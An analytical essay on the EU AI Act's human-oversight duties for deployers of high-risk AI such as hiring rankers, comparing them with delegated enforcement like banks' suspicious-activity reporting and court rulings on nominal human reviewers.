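# Making deployers responsible for human oversight of AI: what delegated enforcement shows

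## The duty, its three possible results, and the idea of delegated enforcement

Human oversight of an AI system means assigning people who can understand, question, override or stop the system while it is in use. Laws and contracts increasingly place part of this work on the organisations that use AI, as well as on those that build it. For example, an employer that buys a system for ranking job applicants has to choose someone on its staff to watch how the system ranks people, train them, and give them enough authority to set a ranking aside. Whether this makes applicants any safer depends on what that person does in practice.

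The company that developed the ranking system and put it on the market is its provider. The employer is its deployer. The EU AI Act's Article 26, *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, uses that term for any person or body "using an AI system under its authority" outside private life. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), deployers must assign oversight to competent people, support them, monitor the system and suspend its use when a risk appears.

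The lawmakers give their reasons for putting this duty on the buyer in the recitals, the statements of purpose that precede the articles. According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 93*, risks come from how people use a system as well as from its design, and deployers are "best placed" to know the use and the people it affects. The EU AI Act's *Recital 91* adds the need to monitor performance in a real-life setting. This reasoning is plausible for the employer. If half the applicants for the night shift hold foreign qualifications, which the system reads badly, the provider may never learn this, but the employer knows it, sees who gets an interview, and can switch the system off right away.

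The employer usually cannot inspect the model, so *Recital 72* of the EU AI Act puts a duty of transparency on the provider to help deployers with opaque and complex systems. Even if the employer could inspect the model, it may have nobody able to interpret what it found. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that intervention depends on understanding when to act and having the control to act. They also distinguish correcting single outputs from longer-term work, such as spotting a decline in performance and retraining the model. An employer with an off-the-shelf product can correct single outputs and perhaps notice a decline, but retraining is up to the provider. The employer is also not impartial, since it bought the system to save money.

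### What the duty can produce

An inspector can quickly confirm that an overseer exists, but learns little from doing so. Gaube and colleagues measure the effectiveness of oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Similarly, in a paper on automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) reserves the word "effective" for human involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". By these measures, a duty to oversee can have three quite different results.

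Real scrutiny is checking that responds to actual risk and changes the outcome when something is wrong. Its observable sign is that overrides track errors. For example, an employer's overseer reinstates applicants whom the system assessed wrongly and mostly leaves the other rankings alone. Defensive over-restriction means refusing, reporting or blocking more than the risk warrants in order to avoid blame. The overseer might send most rankings back for manual review, or the legal department might ban the tool for whole groups of jobs, so that good output is rejected along with bad. Paper compliance means producing the documents, roles and signatures that the rule requires without doing the checking they stand for. The employer collects training certificates, but its hiring decisions are the same as they would have been without an overseer.

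*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, a tool from psychology that helps to tell these apart. The theory separates a checker's sensitivity, the ability to distinguish a wrong output from a sound one, from the checker's bias, a general readiness or reluctance to object. A false negative is a wrong that the checker misses, and a false positive is a harmless case that the checker treats as a wrong. A ranking system also makes false positives, but the terms here refer to the person checking it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong.

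| Result | Wrong outputs overridden (of 100) | Sound outputs overridden (of 900) | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real scrutiny | 70 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| Defensive over-restriction | 60 | 540 | 40 | 540 |
| Paper compliance | 1 | 9 | 99 | 9 |

The usual index of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong outputs that the checker overrides, F is the share of sound outputs that the checker overrides, and z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. For the scrutinising checker, d′ is about 2.2. For the other two it is zero, because one overrides 60% of all outputs and the other 1%, regardless of quality. In these pure forms, over-restrictive checkers and those who comply only on paper are equally unable to tell wrong outputs from sound ones, but differ in how readily they object. Real cases will be less clear-cut, but the table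 shows that a single count can mislead. An inspector who looked only at missed errors would see 30 for the scrutinising checker against 40 for the over-restrictive one and hardly notice the latter's 540 needless refusals, while a manager who looked only at needless refusals would prefer the rubber stamp.

The override rate alone does not show whether an overseer is effective. An overseer who overrides 1% of outputs may be paying little attention, or the system may be wrong 1% of the time. Telling these apart requires knowing which outputs were wrong, which is hard in hiring because nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Fairness is even harder to judge because, as Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, it has several definitions that cannot all hold at once.

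They describe two ways of testing whether a deployer complies. An auditor can use a checklist to check whether the overseer has heard about automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows it to be wrong), whether the overseer has had training, and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can run a trial in which overseers monitor the system for a set period, and record whether the overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. The trial comes much closer to measuring how well oversight works, but it needs specialists and money, and its results may not carry over to another workplace. The checklist is cheap, but an employer with the paper-compliance numbers above could pass every item on it. Without concrete standards, they write, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant".

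The same vagueness can also deter people from using AI. Langer, Lazar and Baum expect this to happen in small businesses that cannot afford a compliance department. Vagueness can therefore lead to opposite results even within one organisation, where an average would describe neither. For example, an employer's lawyers might bar the ranking tool from management posts, where rejected applicants are likelier to sue, while a warehouse supervisor approves three hundred rankings in a morning with little scrutiny.

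### Older versions of the same arrangement

There is still little evidence on deployers, but their position is an example of an old arrangement called delegated enforcement. The state requires private bodies to detect or prevent wrongdoing and threatens them with penalties if they don't. Banks, for example, must report suspicious payments, and landlords must check their tenants' immigration status.

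Much of the legal theory goes back to the law professor Reinier Kraakman. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on parties who are not the "primary authors or beneficiaries" of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. A gatekeeper can disrupt a wrong by withholding cooperation, as an accountant can by refusing to sign false accounts. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions that Kraakman set for this kind of liability:

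1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
2. Private incentives to act as gatekeeper are missing or inadequate.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could take their business.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, whose dealings with the gatekeeper become more difficult.

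The employer meets these conditions unevenly. It has some private reason to catch errors that lead to bad hires, but much less reason to catch errors that screen out good applicants, whom it never meets, so a legal duty serves a purpose. The employer can certainly stop the system, but it is doubtful that it can detect errors at reasonable cost, because a deployer sees so little of the model. Kraakman also distinguished whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, from bouncers, who turn people away on simple criteria, and from chaperones, who monitor and influence a client through a long relationship. A stop button is useful to a bouncer, but most of the work of overseeing a hiring system is closer to chaperoning, which takes far more knowledge.

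*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, raises an objection to delegated enforcement as a whole. It treats gatekeeper liability as a supplement to the direct liability of individuals and firms, worth having only where the combination deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. That depends on many conditions that are difficult to establish. For AI, the obvious alternative is heavier liability for the provider.

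In *The Limits of the Sovereign State*, the sociologist of punishment Garland (1996) described how British governments, faced with high crime rates that police and prisons could not bring down, tried to persuade retailers, car makers, schools and residents that crime prevention was their job too. Garland called this the responsibilisation strategy. The method, according to a 1980 planning text that Garland quotes, was to find whoever had the competence to reduce criminal opportunities, then assess whether they had a responsibility to do so and whether anyone could enforce it. The first step closely resembles the "best placed" argument for deployers. Garland insisted that the state was not simply off-loading work, because it kept its old functions and took on new ones of coordinating and activating others. Where this "governance-at-a-distance" worked, it left the central state more powerful.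 It did not always work. For example, political commitment to Neighbourhood Watch, the scheme in which residents look out for crime on their street, was much greater than its success in preventing crime. Garland also cites two researchers who blamed many failed efforts on the lack of any way to ensure that the people given responsibility accepted the task and carried it out.

Lauren Edelman studied how organisations can accept a task without carrying it out, using the example of American employers after the Civil Rights Act. *Organizations and Law*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, summarises Edelman's 1992 article. The Act outlawed discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. Edelman found that three features of a law leave organisations in this position: ambiguity, rules about procedure, and weak enforcement.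 Employers responded by creating new offices and positions, and responses that survived a legal challenge, or never faced one, spread to other firms. In a 1999 article, Edelman and two co-authors followed one such response, the internal grievance procedure. Employers adopted it to protect themselves from liability, whether or not it reduced discrimination, and some courts came to accept its presence as evidence of a reasonable effort. This is symbolic compliance, and it is a fairly clear risk for AI oversight, because "oversight" is at least as vague as "discrimination" and appointing an overseer is exactly the kind of visible structure that Edelman described.

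### Penalties for only one kind of error

The result of a delegated duty depends heavily on which errors the overseer loses something by making. Suppose the overseer thinks an output is wrong with probability p, and loses M by letting a wrong output through and N by overriding a sound one. Overriding has the lower expected loss when pM > (1 − p)N, that is, when p > N / (M + N). If the two losses are equal, the overseer overrides any output that is more likely wrong than right. If M is 99 times N, the overseer overrides any output with more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and so blocks nearly everything. If nobody ever checks for wrong outputs that were let through, M is close to zero and the overseer blocks almost nothing.

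Many delegated duties penalise only false negatives, because a missed crime is much more likely to cause a scandal than a wrongly refused customer. Economists have modelled how this leads banks to over-report. A similar concern is common in the debate on internet companies. *Shielding the Messengers* (2012), by the American advocacy group CDT, warned that the threat of liability makes intermediaries less willing to host other people's material.

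The formula leaves out the option of not looking. Zittrain recounts two American defamation cases about early online services. CompuServe won in 1991 because the court wrongly believed that it could not screen what users uploaded. Prodigy, which screened its bulletin boards to keep them family-friendly, lost in 1995 because the court held that it had acted as an editor. The court acknowledged that the company might now want to become more passive. Congress soon overrode the Prodigy decision by statute. In *Beyond Liability*, Cunningham sees a related problem in capital markets, where the emphasis on legal duties and liability discourages gatekeepers from taking on fraud detection, and he proposes rewarding those who do it well. If a deployer's liability grew with what its overseer wrote down, the deployer would similarly have a reason to keep fewer records.

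### Policing a tool instead of a stranger

The main reason for caution in applying the older evidence to AI is that banks and landlords police strangers, while a deployer polices a tool that it chose, paid for and profits from. An employer that uses hiring software hardly fits Kraakman's definition of a gatekeeper, because it benefits from the conduct it has to check. Often that conduct is also its own, since the employer, not the software, turns the applicant down.

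Gatekeepers with a stake in the conduct they police have a poor reputation. *The Role of Gatekeepers* (2014), a handbook chapter on financial regulation, attributes gatekeepers' limits in protecting investors largely to the conflict of interest in how they are paid. Spier and Van Loo (2025) conclude that economics no longer supports a broad liability shield for online platforms once the analysis includes a platform's financial incentive to allow bad actors.

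The conflict probably pushes deployers towards paper compliance rather than over-restriction. A bank that turns away a marginal customer loses a small fee, and the customer bears most of the harm. But an employer that overrides its ranking system gives up the saving it bought the system for. High rates of needless refusal among banks and landlords may therefore overstate how often deployers will over-restrict once a system is running. Before the purchase, however, the employer has not yet spent anything on a system, and the defensive choice is not to buy one. Langer, Lazar and Baum fear that small firms will make this choice, which leaves no override log to study.

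Some factors work in the opposite direction. The employer sees its tool's output every day, whereas a bank sees a few payments from someone who may be trying to deceive it. The employer also pays for some of the errors, so it would probably scrutinize mistakes that hurt it, such as a bad hire, more closely than mistakes that hurt a rejected applicant. The named overseer is an employee who may get little of the saving and much of the blame. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do so. Someone in that position might well override the tool too often, at least until a manager complains that hiring has slowed.

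## What European law asks of organisations that deploy AI

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act apply to systems it calls high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs outside certification under EU safety law. Others are high-risk because their provider intends them for a use listed in Annex III, which has eight headings, including employment, education, law enforcement and migration. Software that ranks job applicants is on that list, so both its provider and the employer that uses it have duties.

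### Who has to do what

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems that people can effectively oversee, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. For a tool that ranks applicants, the provider might build a screen showing what lowered an applicant's score and instruct the deployer to reread a sample of rejected applications every week. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider is the first to judge what that means.

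Article 26 binds deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the employer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. It must follow the provider's instructions, use them to monitor the system, and check that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. It must also keep any of the system's automatic logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system.

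If the employer has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national regulator without undue delay. This duty, the strongest in the article, starts only once the employer has such a reason, and an employer that monitors lightly will seldom find one. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty more easily, because following the governance rules of financial services law counts as monitoring.

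A deployer can also become a provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, lists the three ways this can happen under Article 25: putting one's own name on a high-risk system, modifying it substantially, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, even though the supplier's terms clearly exclude this use, could therefore have to meet Article 14 as well.

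Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a system. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone using AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover most private employers. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment must describe how, for how long and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it may affect, the specific risks to them, the oversight measures, and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise. Deployers do not have to test whether the oversight works. They then send the results to the regulator on a standard template. They may reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case or rely on one by the provider, and since July 2026 they may refer to their data protection assessment instead of repeating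 it. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is only a minimum, which leaves member states free to demand stricter scrutiny from public bodies.

### Fines and dates

The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under Article 99 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*). For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. The 2026 amendments extended this relief to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as larger firms with fewer than 750 employees that also meet a financial limit, such as €150 million in turnover. A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a 600-person warehouse company with a turnover of €100 million up to €3 million.

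Member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act, including infringements of Article 27, for which the Act fixes no maximum fine. They also decide how far to fine their own public authorities, which are a large part of the group that Article 27 covers.

Organisations are fined for breaching their duties, so an employer that misses a wrong ranking has not broken Article 26 merely by missing it, although the regulator must consider the number of people affected and the damage when it sets a fine. There is no fine for overriding too many sound rankings. The employer therefore has a clear reason to document its arrangements but a weaker reason to catch any particular error. The regulator must also take into account whether the organisation reported the infringement itself, which reduces the temptation not to look for problems.

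None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management at providers. The Commission had proposed to start the duties only once standards were available, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Council and the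 Parliament insisted on fixed dates. The duties could therefore apply before the standards are available.

Older systems may be exempt for much longer. Cuatrecasas explains that if one unit of a model is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling that model without new obligations until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers deployers, so an employer that buys a ranking tool in 2029 might have no Article 26 duties because the model first went on sale in 2027. Providers update software all the time, so much will depend on which changes count as significant. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

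Because of the delay, the deployer duties have no enforcement record. Nobody has yet paid a fine under Article 26 or argued in court about what competent oversight means.

### A capability that an inspector cannot see

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a theoretical model of liability clauses, describes a difficulty that will remain after 2027. Article 14 requires a capability, that a person be able to override the system, but an outsider can observe only the procedure of assigning someone and training them. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, adds that the capability "decays precisely when the system is good", presumably because an overseer who rarely meets an error gets little practice at spotting one. The table applies the distinction between capability and procedure to the ranking tool.

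| What the law requires | What an inspector can easily see | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and training | A course certificate | Whether the overseer can recognise a wrong ranking |
| Authority | A written power to override | Whether managers object when overrides slow down hiring |
| Monitoring | Logs and minutes of meetings | Whether anyone looked for errors that the instructions do not mention |
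| Ability to stop the system | A working stop button | Whether anyone would press it in the busiest week of the year |
| Impact assessment, where Article 27 applies | A completed template | Whether the oversight it describes takes place |

Bauer concludes that a regulator can verify the capability no better than a client can. This seems too pessimistic, because an inspector could reread a sample of rejected applications, ask what happened the last time someone overrode a ranking, or run the kind of trial that Langer, Lazar and Baum propose. But Article 26 does not require anyone to run such a trial, and it requires only the logs that the system generates automatically, which need not include the overseer's reasons for agreeing.

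Bauer proposes that the provider promise to pay the client if the human safeguard fails, since only a provider confident in the safeguard would make that promise. To compensate the client fully, the payment must be at least v/θ, where v is the value at stake and θ is the probability that the client can establish a failure. If clients can establish half of all failures, the payment must be at least twice the value at stake, and courts may refuse to enforce a sum so far above the actual loss. The promise might work for an employer that buys a faulty product, but it would do little for rejected applicants, who are not parties to the contract and seldom learn that the software misjudged them. For their losses θ is close to zero, so the required payment would be more than any provider could afford.

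Overseers may also lack information. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the AI developers and compliance staff of an Italian bank on hiring systems built around another company's language model. They found that the system's provider may be unable to get the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance, and that the deployer in turn "may struggle to maintain meaningful oversight". They analysed what the law requires and did not measure deployers' performance. In the process they describe, software reads the CVs, scores them and draws up a shortlist before a recruiter makes the final decision. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist never sees the people the software wrongly left out, so extra authority to override the software does not help the recruiter correct those errors.

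### A human in the process does not lower the classification

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it does not change the purpose of the system. Under the draft, a provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that its system only advises a person who makes the decision. Bauer correctly takes the draft to mean that a system stays in the high-risk class when the person cannot in fact overturn its output, but the draft also applies when the person can. For example, a tool that ranks job candidates remains high-risk even if a recruiter can and does overturn its rankings.

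The Act exempts some systems that do minor work, such as performing narrow procedural tasks, preparing for an assessment, or improving something a person has already finished. Human involvement can help show that a system's task is of this kind, but a provider cannot gain the exemption just by requiring it. Software that sorts school applications by grade level may qualify, but scoring or ranking them is more than a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people never qualifies.

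The draft comes closest to defining good review when it discusses another exemption, for tools that compare finished human decisions with past patterns. Such a tool may lead to a changed decision only after "proper" human review. The European Commission explains that this review should be "meaningful and comprehensive" and consider the tool's result together with what the original decision-maker took into account. This would be a demanding standard for the employer's overseer under Article 26, but it applies only to the exemption.

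One of the draft's examples is a case of delegated enforcement, in which an accounting firm uses AI to meet its legal duty to look for money laundering. According to the Commission, the firm acts on its own behalf and not for the police, so the system is not high-risk under the law-enforcement heading. Software that private bodies use for such checks may therefore fall outside oversight duties that would apply to similar software used by the police.

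The guidance is still a draft, which the European Commission published for consultation on 19 May 2026. The compliance-software company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* states that there is no formal timetable. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also will not explain to employers what competent oversight involves, because the Commission is leaving the duties of providers and deployers to separate guidance.

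### How courts have treated nominal reviewers

Data protection law already restricts some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. People subject to such decisions can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved. A company can avoid these rules by showing that a person took part in the decision, so courts have had to consider whether that person made any difference and how much they must do.

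On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one of the Uber cases, the company had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud that its software had flagged. Uber argued that the decisions were not solely automated, because employees in a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that the reviewers' role was much more than symbolic or explained what qualifications and knowledge they had. It therefore treated the deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the logic behind them.

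The Ola case concerned more routine decisions. Ola's software calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud, built earnings profiles that influenced which rides drivers were offered, and deducted money from their pay. The court held that these too were automated decisions with significant effects, and that drivers were entitled to know the main criteria behind them. Article 22 can therefore apply to a company that automates many small decisions, as well as to one that automates a dismissal.

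On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the German credit agency, supplied a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score, it gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The EU court also reasoned that if scoring did not count as a decision, the woman could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the lender might not know how the score worked. It sent the case back to the German court to examine whether national law validly permitted the scoring.

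The reasoning fits the hiring tool quite well. If recruiters interview almost nobody below the top twenty, the ranking may already count as the decision in law, even if a person signs the rejection letters. The Uber judgment also suggests that the employer would have to prove that its overseer did more than sign those letters.

These rulings are only a partial guide to the AI Act. The courts considered whether a human decision took place at all, which is a lower standard than effective oversight, and the claimants mainly gained a right to information. The cases also depended on people who knew that something had gone wrong and could take a company to court. A company could respond to the Uber judgment with more paperwork, by putting its reviewers' qualifications on file. The SCHUFA test is harder to satisfy on paper because it depends on how often outcomes follow the score. But like the override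 rate, it can mislead, because constant agreement may only mean that the system is accurate.

### How much the Act leaves open

The Act arguably requires little of deployers. The provider chooses the oversight measures, and the deployer carries them out with "freedom to organise its own resources". Article 26 sets no minimum time per decision, no maximum caseload for an overseer, and no rate of errors that an overseer should catch. Unlike New York City's law on hiring software, it does not require an outside audit of results. The 2026 amendments also relaxed the Act's general duty to train staff, though not the competence requirement in Article 26. According to Lewis Silkin, the general training duty no longer requires any specific outcome.

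Deployers may also be used to leaving such matters to others. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 industry professionals in Ireland and the UK. Ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on blind faith, and three saw the provider or developer as the one accountable for the system. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, and some participants worked for technology suppliers, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common these attitudes are among deployers. The interviews do suggest that an employer could see "follow the instructions" as most of its duty.

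The case for flexibility starts from the range of systems that Article 26 covers. Someone who oversees software that prioritises emergency calls has seconds to disagree, while a benefits officer may have days. A mandatory ten minutes per case would be dangerous for emergency calls and possibly too short for benefits decisions. A required override rate would be worse, since overseers could meet it by reversing sound decisions at random. Detailed rules can also fail to ensure real oversight. Under Article 14 of the Act, for example, a deployer that uses a system to identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. An inspector can check for two signatures more easily than judge one person's competence, but both people could sign without examining the match. The rule also has exceptions for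 police and border authorities, whose mistaken matches can be especially serious.

Flexibility about methods therefore seems right, but Article 26 is equally flexible about results, which is its weakness. Regulators could let employers organise oversight as they like and still ask them to show, say once a year, how many planted errors their overseers caught and how many sound rankings they overturned. The Commission could recommend this in its coming guidance on deployers' duties without any change to the Act.

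## Banks that must report suspicious transactions

Money laundering means moving illegal proceeds until they look legitimate. The police rarely see the transfers but banks do, so governments require banks to watch their customers' accounts and report what looks wrong. In the United States the main statute is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. A 1992 amendment let the Treasury set minimum standards for a bank's anti-money-laundering programme: internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network still builds its rules on these "four pillars" (FinCEN, 2026).

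Banks must file a currency transaction report for any cash transaction above $10,000. This takes no judgement, but launderers know the threshold and split large sums into deposits just below it. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) explains that the United States introduced the suspicious activity report in 1996 partly for this reason. Banks must file one on anything they consider suspicious. The authorities deliberately left "suspicious" vague, so that launderers cannot plan around a fixed rule and banks have to keep learning how laundering works. Suppose a café owner deposits $9,400 in cash on Monday, $9,700 on Wednesday and $9,200 on Friday. This could be laundering or a good week's takings, and a compliance officer has to decide whether to file a report, which takes between half an hour and three hours.

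The penalties for failing to report can be very large. In October 2026 FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on Bank of America, the third-largest in Treasury history according to *Bank of America hit with $1.2 billion penalty over money laundering allegations* (Brown, 2026). Takáts notes that regulators formally punish banks for lacking proper procedures, but judge those procedures by whether the bank reported the transactions that look suspicious in hindsight. The EU AI Act's duties for deployers are also mostly about procedure, and regulators could easily enforce them in the same way after a scandal.

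A needless report burdens the bank only with paperwork. According to Takáts, American authorities do not fine banks for reporting legal transactions or second-guess the decision to report. A bank falsely reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, and his case reached the newspapers. Most people who are falsely reported never find out, so they can hardly complain. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a joint statement from September 2026 in which regulators told banks that they may discuss suspicious transactions with customers but still may not reveal that they filed a report.

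### The crying-wolf model

Takáts modeled what a bank will do if it is penalized for only one kind of error. The model is called "crying wolf," after the boy who raised so many false alarms that his cries became useless. A transaction is laundering with prior probability α, less than one half. If the bank pays to monitor the transaction, it sees a signal that is either high (suspicious) or low. The signal's precision, δ, is between one half and one. It is the probability that laundering produces a high signal, and also the probability that a legal transaction produces a low one.

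Bayes' rule gives the probability of laundering after each signal:

- after a high signal, β₁ = αδ / (1 − α − δ + 2αδ)
- after a low signal, β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α + δ − 2αδ)

The denominators are the overall probabilities of seeing a high and a low signal. The bank then decides whether to report. The government sees only whether the bank reported, chooses how hard to investigate, and fines the bank an amount F if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report.

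The following example is a simplification with invented numbers. It treats monitoring as free and fixes the chance of an investigation, which the government chooses in the full model. Suppose that 1% of transactions are laundering, the signal is right 90% of the time, a report costs the bank $50, and the authorities investigate 5% of unreported transactions. Out of 10,000 transactions, the bank sees:

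| Signal | Laundering | Legal | Total | Share that is laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 990 | 1,080 | 8.3% |
| Low | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 | 0.11% |
| All transactions | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

Most of the suspicious transactions are innocent, because there are so many more legal transactions to begin with.

The bank reports whenever the expected fine exceeds $50. After a high signal, the expected fine is 0.083 × 0.05 × F, which exceeds $50 when F is above $12,000. After a low signal, it is 0.0011 × 0.05 × F, so the bank reports only if F is above about $892,000. If F is below $12,000, the bank reports nothing. Between the two limits, it reports the 1,080 suspicious cases, of which 8.3% are laundering. Above $892,000, it reports all 10,000 cases, of which 1% are laundering, and investigators know no more than they would with no reports.

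In the full model, the government investigates harder when laundering is more likely, so uninformative reports lead to fewer prosecutions. With the same α and δ, Takáts's formulas imply about 7.5 times as many prosecutions when the bank reports selectively as when it reports everything. Reporting everything leads to as few prosecutions as reporting nothing, but is worse for society because the bank also spends money on monitoring and paperwork, so an official who is unsure how high to set the fine should err on the low side.

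This result depends on two assumptions that may not hold elsewhere. One is that the bank cannot tell the government how suspicious it is. Italian banks have to grade the risk of every report they file. A flood of weak reports does much less harm when investigators can sort them by grade, although a defensive bank may also inflate its grades. The other assumption is that nobody can later verify what the bank knew. If an inspector could establish that the bank had seen only weak signs of wrongdoing, regulators could excuse it for missing the case, and it would have little reason to report everything. Such verification may be easier with AI, since a log can record exactly what an overseer saw before approving a ranking.

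### Moderate fines and a fee per report

Takáts's first remedy is to lower fines to the middle range. This range is very wide in the example only because monitoring is free. If monitoring costs m per transaction, the bank may prefer not to monitor, and the lowest fine that prevents this is (p₁c + m) / (αδI), where p₁ is the share of transactions with a high signal, c is the cost of a report, and I is the chance that the authorities investigate an unreported transaction. If m is $10, the lower limit rises from $12,000 to about $34,000, while the upper limit stays at $892,000. If m is more than $396, the lower limit exceeds the upper one, so any fine that makes the bank monitor also makes it report everything.

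Cheaper paperwork has a similar effect. Suppose software cuts the cost of a report from $50 to $1, while monitoring still costs $10. The bank now reports everything once the fine exceeds about $17,800, but it does not monitor unless the fine is at least about $22,500, so no fine makes it both monitor and report selectively. Takáts expected technology to cause this problem and proposed a second remedy, a fee for each report. In this example, a $49 fee would restore the original range of effective fines. The fee also makes the bank pay for a harm it would otherwise ignore, since each weak report makes all the others less informative. The government could return the money to the industry to avoid burdening it overall.

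A fee is an awkward tool because banks would also pay it when they report actual launderers, but it penalises false positives without anyone having to prove which reports were needless. American law instead penalises both kinds of error directly when employers check immigration status. Takáts also suggests a safe harbour, in which supervisors promise not to fine banks with good reporting records for some period.

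Counterintuitively, the model implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. Greater harm leads the government to investigate more, which raises the bank's expected penalty even if the fine stays the same. In the example, raising the chance of investigation from 5% to 10% halves both limits, to $6,000 and $446,000. A $600,000 fine, which was between the limits before, would now exceed the upper one and make the bank report everything. Takáts therefore argues that the United States may have made a mistake by raising fines under the Patriot Act of 2001.

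The case for lower fines does not apply directly to AI. An employer that objects to a ranking tool's output loses part of the saving, which costs more than filling in a form. Both limits rise in proportion to this cost. At $5,000 per objection instead of $50, they would be $1.2 million and $89.2 million, so a fine that makes a bank report everything could be too small to make an employer object to anything. Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a risky system, which makes some objections particularly expensive, so deployers will probably not flood regulators with needless notifications.

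### American reports and prosecutions up to 2004

Takáts compared the model with American data. FinCEN's fines for failing to file suspicious activity reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $24.5 million in 2003 and $35 million in 2004. The yearly number of reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,400 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 44,500 a year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell, even though estimates of the amount of laundering hardly changed.

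This fits the model but is weak evidence for it. The attacks of September 2001 changed the law, the fines and investigators' priorities at about the same time. Prosecutions had begun to fall before FinCEN levied its first such fine in 2002, although other penalties had been rising since the 1990s. The figures also include only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they would miss a drug prosecution that began with a bank's report.

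FinCEN's testimony is better evidence that banks were reporting defensively, because FinCEN received the reports and could see what was in them. In 2005 it warned that banks were increasingly convinced that the way to avoid trouble was to "file more reports, regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". Regulators called this defensive filing. The warning does not show how many reports were defensive.

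### What inspections did in Italy

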